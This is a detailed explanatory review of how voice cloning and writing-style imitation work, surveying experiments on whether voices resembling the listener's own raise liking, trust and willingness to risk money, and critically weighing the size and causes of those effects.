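# Why people trust AI that imitates voices and writing, and the risks of voice and persona cloning

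## Three kinds of imitation, and how a voice is copied

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce synthetic speech that sounds like them. The clone can speak sentences the person never said. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do something similar with writing. Given a few of someone's emails, they can produce new ones in much the same style. Both abilities have ordinary uses. For example, a patient who can no longer speak can keep talking in a familiar voice, and a company can give its telephone assistant a voice of its own. Fraudsters use them too, because people are more likely to trust a caller who sounds like a relative or a manager. A less obvious concern is that a system might win a person's trust by sounding like that person.

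Whether imitation wins trust, and why, depends on whom the system imitates. When it imitates the listener, it may benefit from what psychologists call similarity attraction, people's tendency to like and trust those who seem similar to themselves. Listeners might therefore like and trust a self-similar voice more, meaning a human or synthetic voice that resembles their own. In principle, this could happen even if they don't notice the resemblance.

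When a voice imitates somebody the listener knows, such as a daughter or a boss, the listener takes it as evidence of who is calling and gives the caller the trust the real person has earned. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025), a conceptual article on security, gives the example of an employee who follows instructions after recognising the boss's voice on the phone. The employee's reasoning is sound, but it rests on the false premise that the boss is speaking.

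A system may also sound human without copying anyone. Most voice assistants have this kind of voice, called a generic synthetic voice. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff note in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (2025) that people often respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. A fluent voice might therefore have some advantage over text on a screen even if it resembles no one in particular.

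The same audio file can fall under any of these headings, depending on who hears it. A clone of Anna's voice is self-similar for Anna, familiar to her brother, and just a voice to a stranger. Evidence that Anna trusts it is therefore a poor guide to what her brother will do. If people trust a clone of their own voice more than a written message, the gain may come from hearing any voice at all, so a generic synthetic voice is a fairer comparison.

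### Four outcomes that go by the name of trust

A listener can rate a voice as trustworthy, like it, do what the speaker asks, or believe what the speaker says. Researchers often call several of these "trust", but a listener can easily do one without another. Many people like a salesman but would never buy a car from him. Someone who gets a desperate call from a "grandson" may send money while half doubting the story, because refusing a real grandson would be worse than losing the money.

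Jaggy and colleagues asked listeners to rate recordings of real people, not clones, for trustworthiness and likability. Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), instead had participants play a form of the trust game, in which a player risks money on another player's good faith. Some of them first heard a message in a clone of their own voice. Choosing to play is stronger evidence of trust than a rating, since a wrong guess about the partner could leave the player with nothing. But it doesn't clearly show that the player believed the message. Most of the messages promised to roll a die that would probably pay both sides, and a participant might have joined because the promise was convincing or because the gamble looked attractive anyway.

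Neither experiment tested belief in a factual claim. To test that, researchers would need to ask something like how likely listeners think it is that a medicine works, before and after a voice tells them it does. Few studies of imitation include questions like this, and a finding about liking does not show whether people believe what they are told.

### The three-part design of 2018

Cloning a voice once meant training a speech system on many recordings of the target person. This was slow, and for most people it was impossible because too few recordings existed. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, a Google team (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a quicker method that joined three separately trained neural networks. Other researchers, including Schanke and colleagues, later reused it.

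The encoder turns a short recording into a voiceprint (also called a speaker embedding), a list of 256 numbers that represents who is speaking. The team trained it on 36 million utterances from 18,000 people to tell speakers apart regardless of the words or background noise. In use, the encoder cuts a recording into overlapping 0.8-second windows, computes a list of numbers for each window and averages the lists.

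The synthesiser takes the text to be spoken and attaches the same voiceprint to every step of it, so the speaker's characteristics can affect each sound. It produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time.

The vocoder turns the spectrogram into an audible waveform. It never receives the voiceprint, because the spectrogram already contains what matters about the speaker.

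Only the voiceprint changes for a new speaker, and the networks stay the same, so a few seconds of audio are enough to copy a voice without extra training. The copies were recognisable but rough, and they often lost the speaker's accent. In one of two test collections, listeners rated how similar clones of new speakers were to the originals, and the average was 3.28 on a five-point scale. They gave two real recordings of the same person 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender 2.25.

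Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of audio to 3.31 with three, then stayed flat at five seconds and dipped slightly at ten. Jia and colleagues attributed this plateau to the voiceprint, a short list of numbers that can hold only limited information about a voice.

### Voiceprints and cosine similarity

The encoder's training pushes voiceprints of the same speaker towards the same direction and those of different speakers apart. The usual way to express how closely two voiceprints agree is cosine similarity, a number from -1 to 1. For two lists of numbers a and b,

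cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

For the lists (3,4) and (4,3), the top line is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each list has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the bottom line is 5×5 = 25. The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so the lists point in almost the same direction. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. A real voiceprint has a couple of hundred entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

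A voiceprint can be used to identify a speaker, measure how alike two voices are, or steer a clone. To identify a speaker, a program scores the similarity between a new voiceprint and a stored one, and accepts the match if the score is above a threshold. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold of 0.45 in *Alania-2*, a company's report on a Turkish cloning system. In a test with 13 speakers, the system rejected 0.5% of genuine matches and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different people. To measure resemblance, researchers use the similarity score itself. To steer a clone, a developer feeds the voiceprint to a synthesiser that has learned from many examples which sounds go with which voiceprints. All three uses work because training strips out most of what varies within one person's speech and keeps what distinguishes people. For the same reason, a good clone should pass an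 identity check that relies on the voiceprint alone, so Saygili and colleagues make the speaker read out a random sentence live.

A voiceprint is a set of numbers, so a developer can edit it. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) shift the voiceprint in particular directions to make a voice sound older or younger, or more masculine or feminine. Jia and colleagues fed their synthesiser random voiceprints and got natural-sounding speech in the voices of people who do not exist. Jaggy and colleagues raise the possibility that a voice assistant could compute a customer's voiceprint and make its own voice more like the customer's.

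Cosine similarity matches what people hear moderately well. Jaggy and colleagues played pairs of male voices to 94 listeners, who judged how different the two voices sounded. The typical correlation between one listener's judgements and the cosine similarities was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order of the pairs. So two voices can be close by the network's measure and still sound different to a given person.

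Scores from different voiceprint networks are not comparable either. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports similarities of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 for the same set of clones on three networks.

Clark and colleagues report the oddest results. On their scale, which is cosine similarity multiplied by 100, clones averaged 81.2, while real second recordings of the same speakers averaged 73.8. By this measure, the clones were closer to the speakers' voices than the speakers' own second recordings were. Part of the explanation may be that the final stage of training rewarded the model for scoring well on the same network that later graded it, though this stage raised the average only from 79.8. A likelier reason is that people sound different from one recording to the next, while a clone stays close to the clip it was made from. An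 early version of the model scored 58.0 against the original clip and 52.2 against another recording of the same person. On noisier, everyday recordings, the real speakers scored slightly higher than the finished model, 79.3 to 77.3.

### What current systems do differently

The main change since 2018 is that many systems now treat speech the way a language model treats text. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft system that replaced the spectrogram with the output of an audio codec, a program that compresses sound into codes from a fixed list. The codec divides each second into 75 moments and uses eight codes for each, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. One network predicts the first code of each moment in sequence, as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word, and another fills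 in the remaining seven. Given the codes of a three-second recording and a new text, VALL-E speaks the text in the recorded voice. It also reproduces the emotion in the recording and the echo of the room.

Systems from 2026 vary in how they take in the recording. Fish Audio's model, described in *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), started out as a text language model and has no separate voice encoder. The reference clip goes into the prompt as audio codes, next to the instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS accepts either a clip with its transcript or a voiceprint. According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the clip better preserves prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, while the voiceprint suits real-time use. The smallest version produces its first sound in 97 milliseconds, fast enough for conversation. ZONOS3-Mini also accepts either input, but its voiceprint gave the closer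 match, scoring 81.2 against 69.8 for encoded clips. It runs in real time on a phone or a laptop, so cloning no longer requires a company's servers.

Three seconds of audio is now a common minimum in research, though more usually helps up to a point. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), similarity ratings rose from 3.87 with two seconds to 4.02 with six, and eight seconds added almost nothing. For Alania-2, cosine similarity rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, but with a full minute of reference audio, speech recognition software got nearly half the characters in the system's output wrong. Commercial services set somewhat higher minimums. OpenAI tells developers to supply a recording of 10 to 60 seconds, plus a separate one in which the speaker consents. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, requires at least 10 seconds and recommends one to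 two minutes.

These figures all concern instant cloning, in which the recording guides the output but the model doesn't change. The alternative is to train the model further on the target voice. ElevenLabs says in its own account, *Voice cloning*, that this gives a more consistent copy, especially for emotional speech that differs from the sample, and recommends about 30 minutes of good audio. Saygili and colleagues use one to five minutes. Their training takes about two minutes and raised average similarity from 0.66 to 0.77 across four speakers. Either amount of audio is easy to find for someone who has many hours of speech online.

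### How a language model copies a writing style

A voice clone determines only how the words sound. A person may type the words, or a language model may write them, in which case the model can also imitate someone's writing.

The simplest way to get a model to imitate a writing style is to describe the style in an instruction, such as "short sentences, no greeting, sign off with 'cheers'". This works only as well as the user can describe the style, and most people cannot describe their own very well. A second way is to paste several of the person's messages into the prompt and ask for another. The model continues the pattern, so nobody has to describe it. VALL-E does the same for a voice, using a three-second recording. The third way is to train the model further on a larger body of the person's writing, which changes the model itself. This takes more text and effort, but the style then persists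 without samples in every prompt. Further training can make a voice persist in much the same way.

Researchers can measure one narrow part of the result with language style matching, which compares how often two people use function words such as pronouns and articles. Persona cloning goes further and tries to make a system write, speak and respond as a particular real person would. Besides the person's writing style, this requires their opinions, memories and habits, which a few pasted emails reveal little about.

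Combining a cloned voice with generated words takes little extra work. In OpenAI's service for live spoken conversation, a developer selects the cloned voice when the session starts and sets the system's behaviour with written instructions.

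## Do people trust a voice that resembles their own?

Three research teams have tested whether people favour voices similar to their own, and all three found that they do. The effect is small where they report figures. Only one team played people clones of their own voices. The other two mostly used strangers who happened to sound more or less like the listener, a much looser resemblance.

### Strangers who sound like the listener

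The "AI" in the title of the paper by Jaggy and colleagues is the neural network that measured how alike two voices were. Participants heard only recordings of real people, which is easy to miss because the paper discusses artificial voices at length.

The key experiment was the last of five, all of which the team registered in advance. Participants in Germany first recorded some sentences so that the network could compute their voiceprints. For each participant, the team then chose 100 speakers of the same gender, whose voices ranged from very unlike the participant's to the most similar in the collection. The clips, each no longer than five seconds, came from public datasets of amateur speakers reading books and Wikipedia articles aloud. After each clip, the participant used two sliders to rate how likable and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. The analysis covers 93 people.

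Participants tended to rate voices more similar to their own as more likable and trustworthy. The team correlated each participant's ratings with the similarity scores, and the typical correlation was 0.15 for likability and 0.16 for trustworthiness. Participants varied a lot. The likability correlation was 0.05 or lower for a quarter of them, who showed almost no preference, and 0.25 or higher for another quarter.

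Resemblance accounts for about 2% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, a share calculated by squaring the correlation between the two. The rest comes from other differences between the clips, such as what the speakers were reading, how well they read it and how good their microphones were.

Jaggy and colleagues sorted the speakers into ten bands by similarity to the listener's voice and fitted a curve to the average rating in each band. On a slider from 0 to 1, the curve rises from about 0.47 in the least similar band to about 0.6 in the most similar, and it gets steeper towards the top. The difference between the extremes is noticeable, at roughly an eighth of the slider, but few of the strangers a person hears will be at either extreme.

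The paper also reports that the statistical model explained 19% of the variance in the ratings. This figure includes differences in how generously people rate everyone, so it can make the effect of resemblance look much larger than it is. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the model explained 21% of the variance in trustworthiness ratings, although the typical correlation with the voice measure was only 0.04.

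In the fourth experiment, Jaggy and colleagues tested whether people prefer average voices, as they often prefer average faces. They scored each male speaker in their collection by his average similarity to all the others, then asked 98 new listeners to rate 100 of the men. Average voices were no more likable than unusual ones, and the link with trustworthiness was negligible (0.04). This makes it less likely that listeners in the final experiment liked voices close to their own simply because those voices were ordinary.

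It is less clear that participants noticed the resemblance. In the third experiment, 90 people compared strangers' voices with their own, and the typical correlation between their judgements and the network's scores was 0.11, against 0.37 when people judged pairs of strangers. Half heard a recording of themselves before each clip and half relied on memory, but this made no difference. Participants also gave lower similarity ratings when comparing a voice with their own than people gave to pairs of strangers, by an average of about a tenth of the slider.

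The match is loose partly because people's judgements are inconsistent. In the second experiment, 45 people judged the same 50 pairs of voices twice, and their first and second judgements correlated at only 0.57, so no measure could match them very closely. Even allowing for this inconsistency, the team estimates that the correlation for people's own voices would be no more than 0.15.

The network's scores predicted whether people would trust a voice about as well as they predicted whether people would find it similar to their own. Resemblance may influence listeners without their noticing, which would make it worrying as a sales technique. Or the scores may reflect something that goes along with resemblance. Two people with similar voiceprints may also be close in age or come from the same region, and a listener might warm to a speaker's accent rather than the voice. The team kept gender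 constant but did not choose speakers by age or accent, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Earlier evidence was weaker. In one study described by Jaggy and colleagues, researchers altered recordings of people's own voices, changing either the pitch (by 20 hertz) or the loudness (by 10 decibels). People preferred the versions with altered loudness, which the researchers interpreted as a preference for the more similar voice. Jaggy's team objects that people can still easily recognize themselves in a louder recording, and they tend to overrate their own voices. Shifting the pitch also adds noise, which may have made those versions less pleasant. Using strangers' voices avoids both problems.

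Few of the speakers sounded very similar to any participant, which limits what the results can show about clones. The authors think that including so many dissimilar voices may have diluted the effect. A clone would sound more like the participant than almost any stranger would. The curve suggests that ratings might be even higher for a clone, but the data stop well short of that level of similarity.

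Jaggy and colleagues argue that even a small effect could matter a great deal in total, because so many people use voice assistants. That is reasonable if the effect lasts, but their participants only gave first impressions of someone reading a sentence aloud and didn't hold a conversation. An assistant's owner learns within days whether it sets alarms correctly, and that may soon matter more than how it sounds.

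### Pitches to investors and backers

The second body of work studies persuasion that involves money. It began with *A Threat or a Promise?* (2023), the doctoral dissertation of Kimberly Hyun, now a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati. Hyun compared the timbre of voices using mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard set of numbers that describe how a sound's energy is spread across the frequencies people hear. If the numbers for two voices are close, the voices have a similar timbre. Voiceprints work in much the same way, except that a network has to learn how to compute them, while a fixed formula produces the coefficients. Hyun and her co-authors published an expanded version of the work in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2026.

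The expanded version starts with *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous*, the team analysed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons. That would be more than 500 pitches a season, so the figure probably counts each pairing of an entrepreneur with an investor. Entrepreneurs did better with investors whose vocal timbre was closer to their own.

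In the Nautilus interview *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), Hyun says that the result holds after accounting for gender and pitch. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that male investors prefer to back men. But nobody assigned entrepreneurs to investors at random, and people who sound alike may have other things in common. An investor from Texas may like a Texan founder because they share acquaintances and tastes, rather than because their voices are similar. Liking someone could also cause the similarity, since people sometimes start to speak more like someone they are getting on with.

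The team's other real-world data came from Kickstarter, a website where members of the public fund new projects. The researchers had recordings of the campaigns' presenters but not of the backers, so they could not measure how closely speaker and listener resembled each other. They measured how close each presenter's voice was to an average voice instead, reasoning that an average voice is, on the whole, closer to more people's voices than an unusual one. Across the 2,791 campaigns in the dissertation, presenters with more average voices raised more money and reached their targets more often.

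This is indirect evidence for an effect of similarity. It is also in some tension with the finding by Jaggy and colleagues that average voices were not more likable, though giving money is different from moving a slider. Recording quality is another possible explanation. A cheap microphone or an echoing room changes the spread of energy across frequencies, which is what the timbre measure captures. Campaigns with money for a good studio might therefore sound more "average" and also do better for reasons unrelated to the presenter's voice.

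One finding from Kickstarter does fit the idea that people use the voice as a stand-in for better information. Hyun found that the presenter's voice made less difference when the site's staff had endorsed the campaign, which gave backers an independent reason to trust it. Hyun also told Nautilus that similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge what they hear. On this evidence, the technique should work best for unknown sellers and on customers who don't look anything up.

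Experiments can avoid most of the problems with the field data because the researchers decide who hears which voice. The dissertation reports five laboratory studies in which people received a recommendation from either a human speaker or an AI imitation of one. The more a speaker's voice resembled a participant's own, the more the participant trusted the speaker and the more likely they were to take the advice. The results differed little whether Hyun used the computed similarity or asked participants how similar the voice seemed. The journal version reports similar results from four experiments in which people listened to advertisements.

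The agreement between computed and perceived similarity is a little surprising, because the two were only loosely related in the German results, when people judged their own voices. The studies used different measures and tasks, but the discrepancy leaves open whether customers could tell that they were being won over by a voice like their own.

The findings are about voices that partly resemble the listener's own, but publicity about the research has mostly concerned voice cloning, as the titles of the University of Cincinnati article and the interview show. The voices on *Shark Tank* and Kickstarter were real, and Hyun tells Nautilus that the AI voices in the experiments did not sound exactly like the participants. The university's article also groups voices that resemble the listener's own with voices of "people we know and trust", although the experiments did not test the second kind.

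The article attributes "hundreds of dollars per contributor" to average voices on Kickstarter, but describes this as an increase in the campaigns' success rate, which isn't measured in dollars. It doesn't give the sizes of the experimental effects. The work mainly adds evidence that the effect has the same direction in a range of settings. In the University of Cincinnati's *Research & Areas of Expertise*, Hyun suggests that call centres could capture a customer's voice in real time and make the AI agent's voice more like it.

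### Clones in a game played for money

Schanke and colleagues cloned people's voices on the spot and used the clones as the voice of a computer-controlled partner in a trust game.

The player starts with $1.25 and can keep it or hand it over to the partner. If the player hands it over, the partner can either take $3.50 and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die. The player gets nothing if the die shows a one and $3.50 if it shows any other number. The partner gets $2.50 whatever the die shows, so rolling costs the partner a dollar. These amounts come from Eyal Zamir's 2024 Jotwell review of the later journal version of the study.

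If the partner is certain to roll, joining is worth 5/6 × $3.50, or about $2.92 on average. Let p be the player's estimate of the chance that the partner will roll. Joining then pays better on average than staying out when

p × $2.92 > $1.25

which means when p is above about 0.43. A player who thinks the partner is slightly more likely to cheat than to roll should still join. Joining therefore shows some trust, but it doesn't take much. In the experiment, the partner always rolled, though players had no way of knowing this.

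The version the team presented at a conference in 2022 had 1,118 participants from the United States and Canada. Each called a toll-free number and read a consent statement aloud. A server recorded the statement, assigned the caller to one of seven groups and, if the group required it, cloned the caller's voice from the recording using the three-part design of 2018. The caller then played the game on a website. Before deciding, some players got no message from their partner, some read a written one, and others heard one in a standard male voice or a clone of their own voice. The team told some players that the partner was an AI system.

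| Message from the partner | Players without disclosure | Players with disclosure | Share who joined (both groups together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 236 | about 68% |
| Written text | 109 | no such group | about 83% |
| Standard male voice | 108 | 107 | about 79% |
| Clone of the player's own voice | 112 | 115 | about 86% |

The shares in the last column follow from the paper's regression coefficients and its overall average of 75.4%. The paper highlights the players who heard a clone and knew that their partner was an AI system; 89.5% of them joined, more than in any other group.

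Comparing that figure with the overall average exaggerates the clone's effect, because about half of all players received no message, which lowers the average. Compared with no message, a written message alone was associated with a rise of about 14 percentage points, and a clone with a rise of 18. Most of the gain seems to come from receiving any message from the partner, which in this game was usually a promise.

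The fairest comparison in the table is between the two kinds of voice, where the clone leads by about seven points. Resemblance may not explain all of that lead. The standard voice was always male, although nearly half the players were women. For them, the clone was also the only voice that matched their gender, which alone might have made a difference.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Seven groups make 21 possible pairs, and some will look different by chance. The disclosed clone beat the standard voice at the usual 5% threshold, but Schanke and colleagues say in a footnote that this difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The clone's advantage over no message was still significant after the correction.

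The clone had no reliable advantage over written text. It did about four points better, but that difference is well within chance, and only 109 people read text, too few to measure the difference precisely. The data are compatible with the clone doing five points worse than text or twelve points better. No group both read text and knew about the AI, so the best-performing clone group also has no exact counterpart. The experiment therefore gives a company little help in deciding whether a chat window or a cloned voice would win more trust.

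### What players knew about the voice

Overall, about 75% of players joined whether or not they had been told about the AI. Schanke and colleagues had thought that disclosure might put people off, citing a field experiment in China in which an automated caller offered customers a new loan. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a machine cut renewals by 79.7%.

The quality of the voices may explain the contrast. The clones came from telephone recordings and sounded rough, and the researchers suspect that many players realised they were hearing a computer without being told. In that case, the disclosure only confirmed what they already thought. The result would then be weak evidence of what happens when a machine sounds completely human and a company reveals that it isn't.

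Zamir also points out in Jotwell that the team told players their partner was an AI system, but never that it was imitating their voice. Someone who doesn't mind talking to a machine may well mind that it has copied their voice to seem trustworthy. The experiment didn't test how players would react to learning about the imitation.

The team ran a follow-up to find out why clones worked. This time all 666 players knew the partner was an AI system. They heard a clone of their own voice, the standard male voice or a voice the program picked at random from a public collection. The team compared each player's recorded consent statement with the partner's message on four acoustic features: basic pitch, the amount of noise in the voice, and the tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. It combined the differences into a single score.

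Clones had lower difference scores, as expected, and players with lower scores were more likely to join. Schanke and colleagues conclude that cloning builds trust by making the partner seem similar to the player. That is plausible, but the score measures acoustic difference rather than how similar the voices seemed to players. The team also randomly assigned the type of voice but not the difference score, so something else associated with a close acoustic match could explain why these players joined more often. A clearer telephone line, for instance, might produce both a closer clone and a more pleasant message.

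The journal version, *Digital Lyrebirds*, improves on the weakest part of the original design. According to Zamir's review, it compares clones with randomly chosen voices instead of the standard male voice. Clones again won significantly more trust, which makes the first result harder to attribute to people disliking one particular male voice. Half the players believed their partner was another person and half knew it was an AI system, but there was no evidence that disclosure weakened the effect.

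The journal version also reports that the effect grew as the audio became clearer. If that trend continued, a current system would have a bigger effect than the rough telephone clones did, because cloning has improved so much since 2018. But it might not continue, because a rough clone may sound like a vaguely familiar stranger, while a very good one may sound like a recording of the player, which people could find more unsettling than reassuring.

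Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2022), in *Ideal Bot Voices for Economic Games Second Experiment*, registered a plan to test whether the voice would still help a partner with a bad reputation. They planned to give the partner a record of high trustworthiness, a record of low trustworthiness or no record, and to combine these conditions with cloned and random voices. Hyun's result for staff endorsements suggests the voice would matter most when there is no record.

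### How large the effects are, and what they are effects on

The seven-point gap between the clone and the standard male voice in the conference game converts to a correlation of about 0.10, which can be roughly compared with the German correlations of 0.15 and 0.16. All three correlations are small by the usual standards of psychology. Differences between the studies could explain why the clone did no better than a stranger who happens to sound similar. Jaggy and colleagues compared the most similar voices with the least similar ones they could find, and their participants risked nothing by moving a slider, whereas players in the game risked money. The game also left limited room for improvement, since two-thirds of players joined even without hearing from the partner.

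The teams also measured different things. Jaggy and colleagues collected ratings, while Schanke and colleagues recorded choices. Hyun measured both, finding that participants reported more trust and accepted more recommendations. The *Shark Tank* and Kickstarter data add decisions about real money, but we don't know what caused those decisions.

The teams' closest measure of belief was whether people accepted a recommendation. This is a rough measure, because a shopper may try a product on a friendly speaker's advice without being convinced that it works.

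## Why resemblance might raise trust, and when it does not

Psychologists have offered at least four explanations for why people might favour a voice like their own. The explanations differ on which listeners should respond most, whether listeners have to notice the likeness, and whether a pleasant, average voice would work just as well. If it would, a company would gain little by copying its customers' voices.

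### Four explanations and their predictions

The idea of similarity attraction, most closely associated with the psychologist Donn Byrne, began with the claim that people like those who agree with them. In one explanation, described by Jaggy and colleagues, people think well of themselves, so they expect a stranger who shares one of their attitudes to have other good qualities too. People may also read too much into superficial likenesses. For example, someone might assume that an adviser who resembles them has the same tastes, and that the advice will therefore suit them.

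Implicit egotism is a simpler explanation because it doesn't require the listener to draw any conclusion about the speaker. Most people feel positively about themselves, and that feeling extends to whatever they associate with themselves, which could include a voice like their own.

Other researchers point to group membership. People tend to treat members of their own group better, and they can tell a good deal about where someone belongs from their voice, for instance from their accent. A related evolutionary argument is that natural selection may have favoured kindness towards people who look or sound like family, because helping relatives uses up the helper's own resources but also helps pass on the genes they share. Close relatives often have similar voices.

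Finally, people tend to like things they can process easily, and few voices are as familiar to them as their own. *Your robot, my voice* (Kuch, Heisler and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people process speech more efficiently when it resembles their own.

| Explanation | Who should respond most | Would an average voice work too? | Does the listener have to notice anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
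| Inferring shared traits | People who know nothing else about the speaker | No | Probably some likeness to themselves |
| Implicit egotism | People who like their own voice | No | No |
| Group or kin | People who share the speaker's accent, age group or family traits | Only if it is typical of the listener's group | Signs of the group, such as an accent |
| Ease of processing | Nearly everyone | Yes | No |

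More than one of these could be true, and there is little direct evidence on most of them. Hyun found that a presenter's voice mattered less once Kickstarter's staff had endorsed the campaign, which fits the idea that people infer shared traits. Kuch and colleagues also cite a 2000 experiment by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, in which people found computer speech more credible when the personality it conveyed matched their own. Credibility is closer to belief than liking is, but the researchers did not match the speech to the sound of the listener's own voice.

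The most relevant result for implicit egotism comes from research on avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds. In *VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), users who liked their own voice preferred to keep it for their avatar, while dissatisfied users leaned towards altered versions closer to an ideal. This is what implicit egotism would predict, although people may want something different from a voice that addresses them than from one that represents them. A better test would be whether people's liking for their own voice predicts how much they favour strangers who sound similar. Jaggy and colleagues found almost no preference in a quarter of their participants, but didn't ask how those people felt about their own voices.

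In the same team's results, ratings rose faster as voices got closer to the listener's own. This gives the kinship argument a little support, because a strong likeness is better evidence of a family tie than a vague one. But implicit egotism could easily produce the same pattern.

### The dispute over average voices

Only the explanation based on ease of processing clearly predicts that people will like average voices in general. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

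The best recent evidence in favour is *Social voice judgement is dyadic* (Bruggisser, Hervais-Adelman and Roswandowitz, 2026), in which 110 listeners rated 30 words spoken by women for attractiveness, likability, trustworthiness and dominance. The researchers then measured each voice's acoustic distance from an average voice. This distance was the strongest predictor of the ratings, and the most typical voices were rated most positively. The result conflicts with the experiment by Jaggy and colleagues, in which average voices had no real advantage.

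Most other work on the question concerns attractiveness, which is less directly related to trust. In 2010, Bruckert and colleagues reported that blending several people's voices produced a more attractive voice. Jaggy and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of blending, which cancels out some of the noise in each voice. Noise is a sign of hoarseness, stress or age, so listeners may have preferred the blends because they sounded cleaner.

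In *No evidence that averaging voices influences attractiveness*, Ostrega, Shiramizu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same technique. They recorded 32 men and 32 women saying "Hi" and made blends of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 voices of the same sex. One group of 96 listeners rated voices as less distinctive the more people went into them, with a drop of almost one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread) from a single voice to a blend of 32. A different group of 99 listeners found the blends no more attractive. The estimated change over the same range was close to zero, and the margin of error allows a gain of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pitch did affect attractiveness, with listeners preferring lower voices in men and, less strongly, higher voices in women, so they could tell attractive voices from unattractive ones even though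 averaging had no clear effect.

The way researchers ask about typicality also affects the answer. Zäske, Skuk and Schweinberger (2020), in *Attractiveness and distinctiveness between speakers' voices in naturalistic speech and their faces*, recorded 64 students speaking vowels and sentences. When listeners judged how much each voice differed from other voices they knew, the more unusual voices were much less attractive, with correlations of -0.85 for vowels and -0.87 for sentences. When other listeners judged how much a voice would stand out in a crowd, the correlation was -0.45 for vowels but +0.28 for sentences. The positive correlation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but a beautiful voice might plausibly stand out.

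Three features of the study make the very strong correlations less impressive. The same 20 people rated both attractiveness and typicality in each experiment, so someone who disliked a voice may also have been inclined to call it odd. The correlations also use ratings averaged across listeners, which hides disagreements between them and tends to produce much higher figures than analyzing each listener separately, as the German study did. Finally, the speakers had copied the style and timing of a recorded model. When the team recorded 21 new speakers without a model, the correlations shrank to -0.46 for vowels and -0.59 for sentences.

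Bruggisser and colleagues avoid the first problem by calculating typicality from the sound itself. Several other differences could explain why they found an effect and Jaggy's team didn't. They used single words spoken by women, whereas the German clips were sentences read by men, with varying texts and microphones. They also measured acoustic distance, which, unlike a voiceprint, may pick up the effects of a cold or poor sleep, so some voices may count as "atypical" only because they sound rough.

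None of this explains why Ostrega and colleagues, who used voices of both sexes, a single short word and a recording booth, found no effect. Perhaps listeners trust odd voices less, rather than trusting average ones more. Blending ordinary students' voices wouldn't reveal this if few of the students sounded odd, and Jaggy and colleagues say their collection may also have had too few very typical and very atypical speakers. This explanation fits all the results reasonably well, but nobody has tested it directly.

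Even if typical voices do have an advantage, it can't explain the preference for self-similar voices. A voice is about equally average for everyone who hears it, so averageness can only explain judgements that listeners share. Resemblance to the listener differs from one person to the next. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* reports two studies, with 993 participants and 156 voices, in which personal preferences contributed substantially to first impressions alongside shared judgements, so both effects could exist.

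Bruggisser and colleagues compared listeners' and speakers' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and conscientiousness. Listeners gave higher ratings for attractiveness, likability and trustworthiness to speakers whose personalities were like theirs, especially when the voice was atypical. Personality made no significant difference to dominance ratings. This finding is close to the original form of similarity attraction, and it suggests another possible reason for the German results. If people with similar personalities also tend to speak in similar ways, listeners might be responding to the personality. To find out, researchers would have to measure similarity of both voice and personality in the same people.

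### Whether people have to notice

In the experiment by Kuch and colleagues, 50 people at a German university talked to a robot that sometimes used a clone of their own voice. The robot was a lifelike android head that looked neither clearly male nor clearly female. Each participant first read five sentences aloud, supposedly to "prepare the interaction", and the researchers used the recording to clone their voice. The participant then acted out the same scripted conversation with the robot three times. The robot played a colleague helping to prepare a meeting, and spoke once in the cloned voice, once in a voice other researchers had designed to suit its appearance, and once in a voice chosen to be unlike the participant's.

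Participants rated the robot's likability on a five-point scale. It averaged 3.61 when it used a clone of their own voice, 3.57 with the designed voice and 3.18 with the dissimilar one. The first two ratings were nearly equal, and both were significantly higher than the third. Kuch and colleagues measured liking but did not ask participants whether they trusted or believed the robot.

Few participants realised that one of the three voices was a clone of their own. Only five recognised it from the start. At the end, the researchers replayed the voices and asked participants whether they had recognised one as their clone. Eight said yes, and seven of them picked the right voice. Once everyone knew that one of the voices was their clone, 38 of the 50 could identify it, compared with about 17 expected from guessing.

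Kuch and colleagues conclude that resemblance probably makes a robot more likable before the user notices it. They did collect their ratings before the reveal, but the comparison has a serious flaw. To make the dissimilar voice clearly different, the team gave participants with male-sounding voices a strongly feminine one, and participants with female-sounding voices a strongly masculine one. They also made the dissimilar voices with a different tool, and some participants thought these sounded like a film dubbing actor or a cowboy. The robot may have been less likable with a dissimilar voice because the voice didn't match the participant's gender or sounded theatrical.

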